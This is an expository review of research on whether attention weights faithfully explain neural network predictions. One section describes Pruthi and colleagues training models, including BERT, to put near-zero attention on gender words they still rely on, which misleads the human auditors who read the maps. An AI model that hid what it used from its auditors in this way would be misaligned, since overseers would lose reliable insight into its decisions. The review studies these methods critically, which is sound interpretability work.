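The simpler network performed better with the recurrent network's weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention contains information about word importance that is useful beyond the model that produced it. This is evidence against the view that the weights are arbitrary, although the advantage over self-learned weights is less than 0.02 on every dataset except diabetes.

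It is less clear whether the weights also show what the recurrent network used. That network read the whole text before computing them. If it had already recognised a review as negative, it could place its weight on negative words, which would help the simpler network. The student networks of Nourbakhsh and colleagues had a similar advantage. The test shows that the weights help predict the label, but they could do so even if the recurrent network's own output depended on other words.

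The fourth test answers their own objection to adversarial weights. Instead of changing weights text by text, they trained a complete second network to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different positions. For each text, training minimised

TVD(new prediction, original prediction) − λ × KL(new weights, original weights)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which sums a_i ln(a_i / b_i) over the positions and grows as the two sets of weights become more different. λ sets how strongly training rewards attention that differs from the original. One network must produce the weights for every text, so it has much less freedom than a separate search for each text. The next table shows the adversary with the highest F1 among those with an average JSD of at least 0.4.

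| Dataset | F1, original network | F1, adversary | Average TVD | Average JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

These networks attend to quite different positions from the originals but perform about as well. Their predictions are almost as close to the originals' as those of networks trained only to imitate them, for which the TVD was between 0.008 and 0.032. So a weaker form of the second premise holds: whole models with very different attention can make nearly the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they call the extent suggested by the text-by-text search "a considerable exaggeration".

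"Attention is not not Explanation" bases its case for preferring the original weights on the last row of the earlier table. An adversary's weights usually worked poorly in the simpler network, and on both film-review datasets they did worse than equal weights. The adversaries in that row were trained with a larger λ than most of those in the table above, so their attention was further from the original. On the diabetes dataset, the adversary's own F1 had already dropped to 0.690.

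The full film reviews are the most telling case. The adversary kept an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original network's, with a JSD of 0.615, but its attention weights reduced the simpler network's F1 to 0.700. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that ordinary training teaches attention something meaningful about words, which an adversary can't easily imitate. That seems right, but the same result shows that a recurrent network can be accurate while its attention map is a bad guide to the words that matter.

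Tutek and Šnajder repeated the adversarial training but drew few conclusions from it. A network trained to copy another's predictions also has to copy its mistakes, which may lead it to use the same patterns in the data and so to have similar attention. This would make adversaries look rarer than they are. They also note that a high JSD can't distinguish a misleading attention map from a second good one unless someone knows which words are relevant. In their view, it counts in attention's favour if the prediction changes when the weights do, because fewer explanations are then possible.

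### Models trained to hide what they use

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversarial models to attend to different positions from the original model, but did not specify which positions. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues chose particular words and trained models to give them almost no attention. They agreed that the weights in the original experiments were unconvincing as rival explanations, since the model would never produce them and nobody would be shown them, but their own models do compute the misleading weights.

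They selected tasks in which certain words were necessary for high accuracy. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data adjusted so that gender was a strong clue. Another was to identify a person's gender from texts labelled according to the pronouns they contained. In a third, each sentence from a film review came with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, and the necessary words were the whole review sentence. During training, a penalty discouraged attention to the necessary words.

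| Task and model | Attention on chosen words, normal → penalised | Accuracy, normal → penalised | Accuracy without the chosen words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician, recurrent | 50.3% → 0.08% | 96.4% → 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Gender, recurrent | 96.8% → below 0.000001% | 100% → 100% | 63.3% |
| Film-review sentence, recurrent | 77.7% → 0.04% | 76.9% → 60.6% | 49.1% |
| Film-review sentence, BERT | 59.0% → below 0.01% | 90.8% → 90.9% | 50.4% |

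In the gender task, none of the architectures Pruthi and colleagues tried got more than 72.6% of cases right without the pronouns. A model that reaches 100% must therefore be using them, even though it puts almost no attention on them. The recurrent model for film reviews lost much of its accuracy, which Pruthi and colleagues attribute to its limited capacity, but BERT lost none.

To see how this was possible, they set the remaining attention on the pronouns to exactly zero after training. The recurrent model still classified over 99% of cases correctly, so the information had already moved into the hidden states of other words. The accuracy of a model without recurrent connections fell to about 50%. This model had kept a tiny weight on the pronouns but had much larger vectors for them, so the product of weight and vector still influenced the sum.

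Three graduate students then judged highlighted biographies from recurrent models that classified people as surgeons or physicians, 50 for each kind of attention. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and 0% with penalised attention, although the penalised model also relied on gender. They rated the trustworthiness of the ordinary attention maps 3.00 out of 4, the penalised maps 2.67, and maps from an adversary trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method 1.00. The adversary's maps often put all the weight on one uninformative word. Three participants are too few for precise percentages, but they agreed with one another almost perfectly.

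This experiment refutes the idea that attention is faithful by design. An auditor who has only a model and its attention maps can't rule out reliance on gender by finding low weights on "she" and "he". The experiment is weaker evidence about normally trained models, whose objective doesn't reward concealment. Pruthi and colleagues point out that even if ordinary attention weights do provide insight, using it requires knowing the model's training objective.

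### Trust, and experiments on language models

*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) tested whether explanations help people predict when an image classifier will be right, which is a different question from the one its title seems to settle. Akula and Zhu divided 180 people into nine groups and showed them the classifier's predictions for photographs of birds. Eight groups also saw explanations, each from a different method. The participants then judged which images the classifier would get right. The five groups with heatmaps did not do significantly better than the group with no explanation. Two groups with other kinds of explanation did. One was shown influential concepts, such as stripes, and the other was told what change would have led to a different answer.

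Akula and Zhu use "attention" for any map of important image regions, including maps computed from gradients. None of their five heatmap methods displayed learned attention weights, and their classifier was a convolutional network without the attention layers discussed here. Their result suggests that any heatmap, even an accurate one, may teach people little, because it shows where the evidence lies but not how the model used it. The result doesn't bear on whether attention weights are faithful.

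Researchers have since tested attention in language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, shifted attention towards articles, prepositions and punctuation by adding a constant to those tokens' attention scores before the softmax. They did this in every layer and head, and the models used the new weights in all later computation. This avoids a weakness of the early shuffling experiments, which changed the weights only at the last step.

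At the strongest setting, these tokens received 16 to 24% more attention. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no change in behaviour, LLaMA-3.2-3B seemed to get worse, and for OPT-1.3B gains and losses roughly cancelled out. But other experiments in the paper suggest that such tokens do help the models. For instance, inserting commas at clause boundaries improved later predictions. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through the content of their hidden states, not through the amount of attention they receive.

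The evidence for that conclusion is still limited. All the models are small by the standards of 2026, and each LLaMA model was run with only two seeds. The shift in attention was confirmed for tokens five positions back, but not at the distances of 40 to 90 where the behaviour failed to change. Applying the same push to every head could also help some heads and disrupt others. The experiment does show that a higher average weight on a kind of token does not necessarily give it more influence on the output.

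*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) told a language model not to use a certain word and found nearly identical average attention weights when it obeyed and when it failed. This is the reverse of the adversarial searches, which produced the same prediction from very different weights. Among the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both. These averages do little to explain why the model disobeyed, although averaging over all heads and layers could conceal a difference in a few heads.

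## Why can attention point to an input that did not matter?

An attention weight is only one of the quantities that determine how much an input affects a prediction. The others are easiest to see in a classifier with two labels and a single attention layer. Its output layer turns the weighted sum into a logit, the number that the logistic function converts into a probability. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the logit is itself a weighted average, as Tutek and Šnajder point out:

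logit = a_1 r_1 + a_2 r_2 + … + a_n r_n

Here r_i is the *readout* of position i, the logit that the output layer would compute if position i had all the weight. An attention map shows the weight a_i, but not r_i or which inputs shaped the hidden state from which r_i is computed. It can therefore mislead even when the network is well trained and accurate.

### A hidden state may contain another word's evidence

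Suppose a recurrent network processes the inputs 0, 4, 0, 0 and 0, where only the second contains any evidence. Each hidden state is the current input plus 0.8 times the previous hidden state, so the hidden states are 0, 4, 3.2, 2.56 and 2.05. If position 5 has an attention weight of 0.8 and the other positions have 0.05 each, the weighted sum is 2.13, and 1.64 of that comes through position 5. The fifth input therefore has the highest attention weight even though the entire sum originates from the second.

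Pruthi and colleagues' recurrent gender classifier moved information from the pronouns in a similar way, and transformers do this too. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reports that information from different input words mixes heavily inside a transformer. A trained lookup procedure could still identify most of the original words from their hidden states, though less reliably in later layers. So the hidden state for "film" can contain evidence from a nearby "boring" even when "film" can still be recovered from it.

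Tutek and Šnajder plotted the readouts for individual film-review sentences. In an ordinary recurrent network, most words, including neutral ones, gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. When the readouts are this similar, the weights hardly affect the prediction. If every r_i is 2, the logit is 2 whatever the weights are. This helps explain why shuffling the weights changed so few predictions in Jain and Wallace's experiments.

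One remedy is to train the encoder so that each hidden state stays close to its own word. Tutek and Šnajder tried several ways to do this. *Tying* adds a penalty proportional to the average squared distance between the hidden state h_t and the vector that represents word t before the network adds context. Another hides 15% of the words during training and requires the network to predict them as well as classify the text. The table gives F1 as a percentage for additive attention and, in brackets, the loss of F1 after the attention weights are shuffled.

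| Dataset | Ordinary training | Tying | Predicting hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 84.2 (−5.0) | 83.5 (−18.0) | 82.8 (−15.6) |
| News articles | 95.9 (−3.9) | 95.0 (−14.6) | 95.2 (−6.6) |
| Full film reviews | 88.3 (−13.4) | 87.1 (−43.3) | 87.5 (−26.5) |
| Type of anaemia | 92.4 (−22.4) | 91.3 (−27.6) | 89.7 (−37.7) |

Tying reduced accuracy only slightly and made the predictions depend much more on the weights. For news articles, it also lowered the average probability read out from a single word from 0.89 to 0.62, much closer to the neutral value of 0.5. These results show that the readouts now differ between words, but not that the highlighted words supplied the evidence, because the datasets contained no record of which words were relevant. Tutek and Šnajder warn that the method isn't foolproof. In networks with three recurrent layers, its effects were inconsistent,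 and the ordinary network for news articles lost only 0.1 points of F1 when they shuffled its weights.

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) proposes two ways to keep hidden states different from one another. One makes each new hidden state orthogonal to the average of the earlier ones. The other penalises *conicity*, a measure of how closely the vectors cluster around one direction, during training. According to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), a survey, both designs lowered conicity in tests on twelve datasets. However, a hidden state can differ from the others without representing the word at its own position. If a network swapped the contents of two positions, its hidden states would be just as distinct, but a high weight on either position would highlight the wrong word.

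Chrysostomou and Aletras instead multiplied each hidden state h_i by a learned score s_i that depends only on the word, not its context. The weighted sum becomes a_1 s_1 h_1 + … + a_n s_n h_n. They then deleted words from the text in order of importance until the predicted class changed. The results below are for the simplest version of the score.

| Ranking and type of attention | Share of words deleted, without the score | With the score |
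|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, additive | 44% | 39% |
| Attention weight, dot-product | 60% | 52% |
| Weight multiplied by gradient, additive | 32% | 17% |
| Weight multiplied by gradient, dot-product | 41% | 21% |

The remedy helped the ranking that uses gradients much more than it helped the plain attention weights. By another measure, it made the plain weights slightly worse. Under additive attention, deleting only the word they ranked highest changed 7.3% of predictions, down from 8.4% without the remedy. A likely reason is that h_i is now multiplied by s_i as well as a_i. The gradient with respect to a_i includes s_i, but a heatmap of the weights does not.

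### A small weight can multiply a large vector

Even if no information moves between positions, differences in the readouts can make the input with less weight matter more. Suppose two inputs have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and readouts of 0.1 and −2. They add 0.07 and −0.60 to the logit, for a total of −0.53, so the probability of the positive label is 0.37. The first input has more weight, but the second decides the label. Moving all the weight to the first input would raise the probability to 0.52. In Pruthi and colleagues' model without recurrent connections, the pronouns affected the prediction in this way, through tiny weights on large vectors.

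In a transformer, an attention head first transforms each hidden state x_j into a new vector f(x_j), and it averages these transformed vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed *norm-weighted attention*, which measures a position's importance by the length of the vector it adds:

‖a_ij f(x_j)‖ = a_ij ‖f(x_j)‖

They applied it to BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the length of f(x_j) typically varied by about 22% around its average. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length, but the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT thus reduces the influence of common words through the size of their vectors, which an ordinary attention map doesn't show. In a translation system, norm-weighted attention also produced more accurate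 word alignments than the weights alone.

Length is not enough when vectors point in different directions, since long vectors can cancel each other. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, take direction into account as well. If v_j is the transformed vector at position j and o_i is the output of the head at position i, the contribution weight is

c_ij = a_ij × (‖v_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(o_i, v_j)

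The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Contribution weights sum to 1, like attention weights, but they can be negative. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the three weighted vectors add up to an output of (2, 1).

| Position | Weight | Vector | Weighted vector | Its length | Contribution weight |
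|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | (−2, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | (10, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.2 | (0, 5) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.2 |

Attention ranks A first. Norm-weighted attention correctly ranks B first but can't distinguish A, which works against the output, from C, which adds to it. The contribution weights make that distinction.

Contribution weights still describe the output of an attention layer, not the prediction. If the rest of the network used only the second coordinate of that output, C would supply all the evidence despite its contribution weight of 0.2. To find out what mattered for the label, we have to know how the later layers use the output.

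Different weights can give the same output vector for a head, as well as the same prediction. *On Identifiability in Transformers* proves this for texts with more positions than the head's vectors have dimensions. It proposes *effective attention*, which removes the component of the weights that becomes zero when multiplied by those vectors. The remaining weights still apply to hidden states that mix information from different inputs, so they don't identify the original inputs.

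### Attention weights can't show that an input counted against the label

Softmax weights are never negative, so they don't show whether an input supports or opposes a label. In the example with readouts of 0.1 and −2, both inputs get positive weights, although the first favours the positive label and the second opposes it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) describe a similar case in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, where a model classifies a review as negative although it praises the "good service" as well as complaining of "horrible garbage". Someone who takes every highlighted word as a reason for that classification would count the praise as a reason too.

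To measure how often this happens, they remove the input position with the largest absolute score in a map. The resulting fall in the model's confidence, ΔC, is the comprehensiveness of that position. A positive score implies that removal should lower the confidence, making ΔC positive, and a negative score implies the opposite. If the score and ΔC have opposite signs, the map fails the test for that input, which they call a *faithfulness violation*. For an ordinary attention map, a violation means that the model became more confident when the most highlighted position was removed.

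Liu and colleagues removed inputs in three ways (deleting them, setting their attention to zero and replacing them with a blank) and averaged the results. The data included reviews, news articles, pairs of questions and questions about photographs. The table shows the share of violations in transformers and in simpler networks, such as recurrent ones.

| Score | Simpler networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
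| Random | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention weight | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Weight multiplied by vector length | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Weight multiplied by gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

In transformers, the attention map was hardly better than a random one on this test. Multiplying the attention weights by vector length helped only a little, because the scores remained non-negative. Multiplying them by the gradient helped far more. With a linear output layer, the gradient of the logit with respect to a_i is r_i, so the product a_i r_i is exactly what position i adds to the logit. In the example, the products are 0.07 and −0.60. If more nonlinear layers follow the attention layer, the gradient describes only the effect of small changes, whereas the test removes an input completely.

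Attention maps fail the test partly because their weights have no sign, but choosing a better top-ranked word also reduces violations. Liu and colleagues tested the gradient's sign and size separately on Yelp reviews, where raw attention had 31% violations. Adding only the gradient's sign reduced violations to 16% without changing the top-ranked word. Multiplying attention by the gradient's absolute value, which kept every score non-negative but could change the top-ranked word, reduced violations to 15%. Multiplying by the full gradient reduced them to 2%.

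The test examines only one position per input, and it counts a rise in confidence of 0.001 as much as a rise of 0.5. A violation contradicts the common assumption that highlighted words support the answer, but it does not refute the claim that attention shows which words the network used. A network that weighed the praise against the complaint did use the praise, so a map that highlights the praise may correctly show what the network used.

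### Transformers put spare weight on uninformative tokens

A head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant. Many transformers place much of that weight on *attention sinks*, tokens that contain little or no information about the text. In BERT, these include punctuation marks and the separator between passages. In models that generate text, the sink is usually the first token.

A sink can keep a head from adding unwanted information. Suppose ten words have vectors of length 5 that all point in the same direction. If the head weights them equally, its output has length 5. If a sink token with a zero vector gets a weight of 0.9, the words share the remaining 0.1, and the output shrinks to length 0.5. The highest weight in the map then means that the head contributed almost nothing.

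Kobayashi and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in BERT. For separators, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so larger weights tended to multiply shorter vectors. For commas and full stops, the correlation was −0.25. Norm-weighted attention gave all these tokens much less importance than the attention weights alone did. Kobayashi and colleagues also cite earlier research in which changing the separator's weights did not affect BERT's predictions of hidden words.

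Cunningham and Cirone report that in the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token receives 70.8% of the attention on average but has a contribution weight of only 14.2%. For LLaMA-1B, the figures are 63.2% and 24.3%. They list the same values for LLaMA-3B as for the 8B model, so one of those rows may be a copying error.

Besides being short, a sink's vector may partly cancel the vectors of other tokens. Cunningham and Cirone found that it tends to point away from them. In the ten-word example, suppose the sink's vector has length 0.5 and points in the opposite direction. With a weight of 0.9, it subtracts 0.45, which leaves an output of length 0.05. With a weight of 1, the output would have length 0.5 again, but in the sink's direction. This agrees with their finding that the output is shortest when the sink has less than all the weight.

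They tested whether this opposition matters by shrinking the sink's vector in most layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B. As the vector shrank, perplexity rose steadily, meaning the model got worse at predicting the next token. A sink can therefore be necessary for the model to work well without being evidence for any particular answer.

In the main test of contribution weights, Cunningham and Cirone ranked tokens by four measures, from attention alone to the absolute value of the contribution weight, and removed increasing shares of them from the attention layers. They tested four language models of seven or eight billion parameters on school mathematics problems and educational web pages. Of the four measures, contribution weights led to the largest rise in perplexity when they removed the top-ranked tokens and the smallest when they removed the lowest-ranked ones. Attention alone did worst, adding vector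 length improved the results, and adding direction gave the largest further gain. On several question-answering tasks, LLaMA-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy at higher removal rates with contribution weights than with the other measures.

These tests protected the sinks from removal. When Cunningham and Cirone allowed their removal, deleting the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. They interpret this as attention wrongly ranking sinks as critical. But a measure does well on the removal test if removing its top tokens does great damage, and the tokens with the most attention were ones the models could not work without. The main results support the narrower conclusion that contribution weights are the better guide among tokens that carry content.

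Even that conclusion applies to the inputs to attention layers, not to the words of the text, because the experiments zeroed vectors inside those layers. The experiments also used absolute values, so they did not test whether a negative contribution weight correctly marks a token that opposes the prediction.

### One layer's map leaves out the rest of the network

A single layer's attention map doesn't show the mixing in other layers or the information that bypasses attention through *residual connections*. A residual connection adds the attention layer's output to the vector already at that position, so information in that vector can reach the next layer without being weighted by attention.

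*Attention rollout* attempts to follow both routes. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads in layer l to obtain a table of weights W_l, mix it equally with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection, and multiply the results across layers:

A_l = 0.5 W_l + 0.5 I

R = A_L A_(L−1) … A_1

For example, suppose a classifier uses the final vector at position P. In layer 1, position A gives all its attention to position B, while P attends only to itself. In layer 2, P gives all its attention to A. The last layer's attention map shows only A. Rollout assigns half of P's final vector to P itself, a quarter to A and a quarter to B, so it recovers the indirect path from B.

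The equal split between attention and the residual connection is an assumption. If the vector that A received from B was tiny compared with A's own, B's true share would be close to zero, but rollout would still give it a quarter. Rollout does not account for vector length, direction or the nonlinear steps between attention layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention, not an exact account of how hidden states change.

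Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the missing verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. In "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key", not "cabinets". The transformer was right 96% of the time. For 2,000 sentences, they replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the rank correlation between these changes and each kind of map.

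| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

At the last layer, rollout is a large improvement over raw attention. But raw attention from the first layer does almost as well as rollout, at 0.69, which suggests that much of the benefit on this task might come from using weights that still refer to recognisable words. Abnar and Zuidema also compared the maps with gradients on a larger model trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. The correlation rose only from 0.09 for the last layer's raw attention to 0.13 for rollout. They also tried *attention flow*, which treats weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum that can flow from each input. It scored 0.14, and the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

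Rollout has another problem in language models that generate text. Each token can attend only to earlier ones, so tokens near the beginning appear in more paths and receive more weight. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such models and compared it with a new method that changes attention scores and observes the output. On photographs, rollout had a mean average precision, which measures how well a ranking picks out the annotated items, of 43.6, and the new method had 65.5. On questions about texts, the scores were 23.1 and 73.7. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced the new method, and agreement with annotations tests the evidence claim more than it tests what a model used.

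Rollout also gives the same map for every possible label. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that the map doesn't depend on which class has the highest score. If a photograph contains a cat and a dog, rollout can't separate the evidence for "cat" from the evidence for "dog".

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts from the score of one label and works backwards through the network. At each step, it divides a unit's score among its inputs, usually in proportion to what each one added, so that the total stays the same. In the earlier example, it would divide the logit of −0.53 into 0.07 and −0.60. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that the rule for dividing the score is a choice and that every attribution method makes such assumptions. For some simple networks, one version of layer-wise relevance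 propagation gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient.

Liu and colleagues compared several of these methods on two transformers that answer questions about photographs. The table also includes comprehensiveness, for which higher scores are better.

| Method | Violations | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8% | 0.028 |
| Attention weight, last layer | 45.4% | 0.136 |
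| Rollout | 43.4% | 0.073 |
| Relevance propagation, last layer | 46.1% | 0.148 |
| Relevance propagation with gradients, all layers | 26.5% | 0.194 |
| Attention with gradients, all layers | 21.2% | 0.318 |

Following attention through more layers did not help by itself, as rollout had about half the comprehensiveness of the last layer's raw weights. The two best methods used all the layers and included gradients, which connect the map to a particular answer. As in the earlier tests, removing inputs may favour methods that use gradients, and the comparison covers only two models of one kind. Even the best method gave the wrong sign to its top-ranked input in about one case in five.

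## Can attention find a spoken word hidden in noise?

Most of the tests so far had no record of where the evidence for a label was in the input. Mahmood and colleagues planted the spoken word "cat" in café noise so that they would know where it was, then checked whether temporal attention picked out the moments that contained the word.

They had designed their network, DECENNT, mainly for resting brain scans, where the important moments are unknown. In the speech test, "cat" represents the disease and the noise represents everything else in the scan.

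### Making the clips

The words came from a public dataset described in *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018). Volunteers recorded single words on phones and laptops, wherever they were. A program then kept only the loudest second of each recording, which tends to put the word in the middle of the clip.

Mahmood and colleagues added each of 1,515 recordings of the word "cat" to two seconds of café noise, starting at a random point. Another 1,515 two-second clips contained only café noise. The network learned to tell the two kinds of clip apart from one label per clip, and never received the location of the word.

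A loud word would have made the task trivial, so they scaled the word and the noise to the same amplitude before adding them. They then scaled down the combined second so that its values were no higher than those in the rest of the clip. They converted each clip into a mel-spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. Each column is called a frame.

They don't report the signal-to-noise ratio, the word's power relative to the noise's. Equal amplitudes don't determine this ratio, because a short word can reach the same peak as steady noise but have much less average power. *Combination of Time-domain, Frequency-domain, and Cepstral-domain Acoustic Features for Speech Commands Classification* (2022) mixed recordings from the same dataset with noise at three ratios. At 20 decibels the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, at 10 decibels it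 has 10 times, and at 0 decibels the two are equal. Scores at several ratios would show whether attention still finds the word as it gets harder to hear.

### How DECENNT weights each moment

DECENNT does not average hidden states directly. A bidirectional recurrent network first reads each frequency band over time and computes a vector for every band at every frame. At frame t, a self-attention layer compares the bands with one another and produces a table of weights, W_t, which Mahmood and colleagues interpret as the connections between bands. Temporal attention then combines the tables in four steps:

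1. Add the tables of all frames to get a global table, W_global.
2. Multiply each W_t by W_global, entry by entry.
3. Feed the result into a small trained network, which outputs one number, α_t.
4. Compute the final table, W_f = α_1 W_1 + α_2 W_2 + … + α_T W_T, from which another small network predicts the label.

The published formula doesn't apply a softmax to α_t, so α_t can be positive, zero or negative. Mahmood and colleagues call the weights in their plot normalised but don't explain how.

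The normalisation matters because they counted a frame as attended if its weight was above 0. Under a softmax every frame would have counted, but 622 of the 696 frames they scored did not, so they can't have used a softmax. They probably didn't just rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 either, since that would normally leave only the lowest frame at exactly 0.

*Through the looking glass* (Mahmood, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes a successor to DECENNT with nearly the same temporal attention. The attention formula has no softmax either, although the plotted weights run from 0 to 1 for each person. The paper's main text does not repeat the keyword test.

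If the weights can be negative, a frame can influence the prediction without counting as attended. A frame with α_t = −2 subtracts twice its table from W_f, which could affect the prediction more than a frame with α_t = 0.1, but only the second frame passes the rule. If many of the 622 frames had weights well below 0, the scores understate how much of the clip the network relied on. The published counts are consistent with this, but also with weights of exactly 0, which would remove those frames from the sum.

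### What the scores mean

Mahmood and colleagues plotted the attention weights of eight test clips and reported these counts:

| | Frames inside the marked second | Frames outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight above 0 | 56 | 18 |
| Weight of 0 or below | 291 | 331 |

*Precision* is the share of attended frames that fall within the marked second, 56 / 74 = 0.76. *Sensitivity* is the share of marked frames that received attention, 56 / 347 = 0.16. *Specificity* is the share of unmarked frames that received no attention, 331 / 349 = 0.95. The *base rate* is the share of all frames that are marked, 347 / 696 = 0.50.

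Half of all randomly chosen frames would fall within the marked second, so attention's precision was about one and a half times what chance would give. The specificity of 0.95 is higher but less informative, because attention selected only 74 frames, and any map that selects so few will exclude most of the unmarked frames. The table compares DECENNT's scores with those expected from maps that ignore the sound.

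| Map | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECENNT's attention | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| 74 frames at random | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 74 frames from the middle of the clips | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Every frame | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The third row is a problem for the experiment. A one-second recording that fits inside a two-second clip always covers the clip's midpoint. If all starting points are equally likely, a map that highlights the middle 0.21 seconds of every clip selects as many frames as DECENNT did and beats it on all three scores.

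The scores alone therefore can't show that attention follows the word. Maps of individual clips can show this if the highlighted frames move when the word moves, and Mahmood and colleagues report that the attended moments in their plots match the word's position. One could measure this by scoring each map against the marked seconds of its own clip and of other clips. A map that only favours the middle of the clip would score equally well on both.

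The counts also show that the test was small. The total of 696 fits eight clips of 87 frames, with each frame lasting about 23 milliseconds. That would mean each clip contributed only one map, although the plot shows ten training runs per clip. About half of the frames are marked, as expected if all eight clips contained the word. In that case, the scores don't show what attention does when a clip contains only noise.

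Neighbouring frames are not independent observations. Sound changes little in 23 milliseconds, and the recurrent network passes information from frame to frame, so high weights are likely to occur in consecutive frames. The 18 false positives add up to 0.4 seconds and could be a single stretch in one clip or brief errors in all eight clips.

The number of independent observations is therefore closer to eight than to 696. Suppose a clip passed if its highest weight fell inside the marked second, and that each clip had a one-half chance of passing by luck. All eight would pass by luck only once in 256 tries, but six or more would pass about 14% of the time. The experimenters had 1,515 clips with the word, so they could easily have used a larger sample.

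### Why most of the marked second got no attention

Mahmood and colleagues would have liked attention to cover the whole word, and they offer two reasons why it didn't. First, they marked the full second, but the sound of "cat" lasts half a second or less on average. Second, the network may detect only a part of "cat" that differs from the noise.

To see how much the first reason can explain, suppose the word fills half of the marked second. Then about 174 of the 347 marked frames contain it, and the base rate falls to 0.25. The new scores depend on where the 56 correctly attended frames lie within the second.

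| Ground truth and location of the 56 frames | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full second, as published | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Half a second, all 56 in the word | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Half a second, the 56 spread evenly over the full second | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

In the better case, tighter marks double sensitivity, and precision is three times the base rate. Attention still misses two thirds of the word, so the first reason is not a full explanation. In the other case, tighter marks don't raise sensitivity, and precision is still only one and a half times the base rate.

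Tighter marks would also make the test fairer. The word usually sits in the middle of its one-second segment, so a mark around the word alone would not always cover the clip's midpoint. A map that always highlights the middle would then have a precision of about 0.5 instead of 0.95, though that is still twice the base rate.

The second reason is plausible. On average, attention selected seven marked frames per clip, or about 0.16 seconds, which is long enough for a single speech sound. If the vowel alone distinguishes "cat" from café noise, the network doesn't need the consonants, and a faithful map could leave them out. The ground truth marks the whole word even if the network needs only part of it. Low sensitivity is therefore weaker evidence against attention than low precision would be.

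Finer marks could test this explanation. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026) uses a forced aligner, a program that finds where each speech sound in a recording begins and ends. It compares these boundaries with the peaks that Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heatmap method, produces for a detector of synthetic speech. The peaks clustered near the boundaries when the detector classified speech as human, at median distances of about 10 to 15 milliseconds, but inside the sounds when it classified speech as synthetic, about 37 to 56 milliseconds from a boundary.

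One could run an aligner on the noise-free "cat" recordings and check whether DECENNT's attention concentrates on the same speech sound in every clip. Frames of 23 milliseconds are too coarse to reproduce the smallest of those distances, but they should be short enough to separate the vowel from the consonants.

### The network may have detected something other than "cat"

Even perfect scores would not show whether the network had detected the word itself. The noise-only clips had nothing inserted into them, so the word is only one of several differences between the two kinds of clip.

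In DECENNT's experiment, the target word is "cat" and the comparison clips have no inserted word, so a network that responds to any clear voice could classify the clips correctly. The café noise may include distant voices, but a network could tell a nearby speaker from a murmuring crowd without recognising the word. Warden stresses that keyword detectors must ignore unrelated speech, and the dataset has ten words for testing this, including "cat", but DECENNT's experiment doesn't test it.

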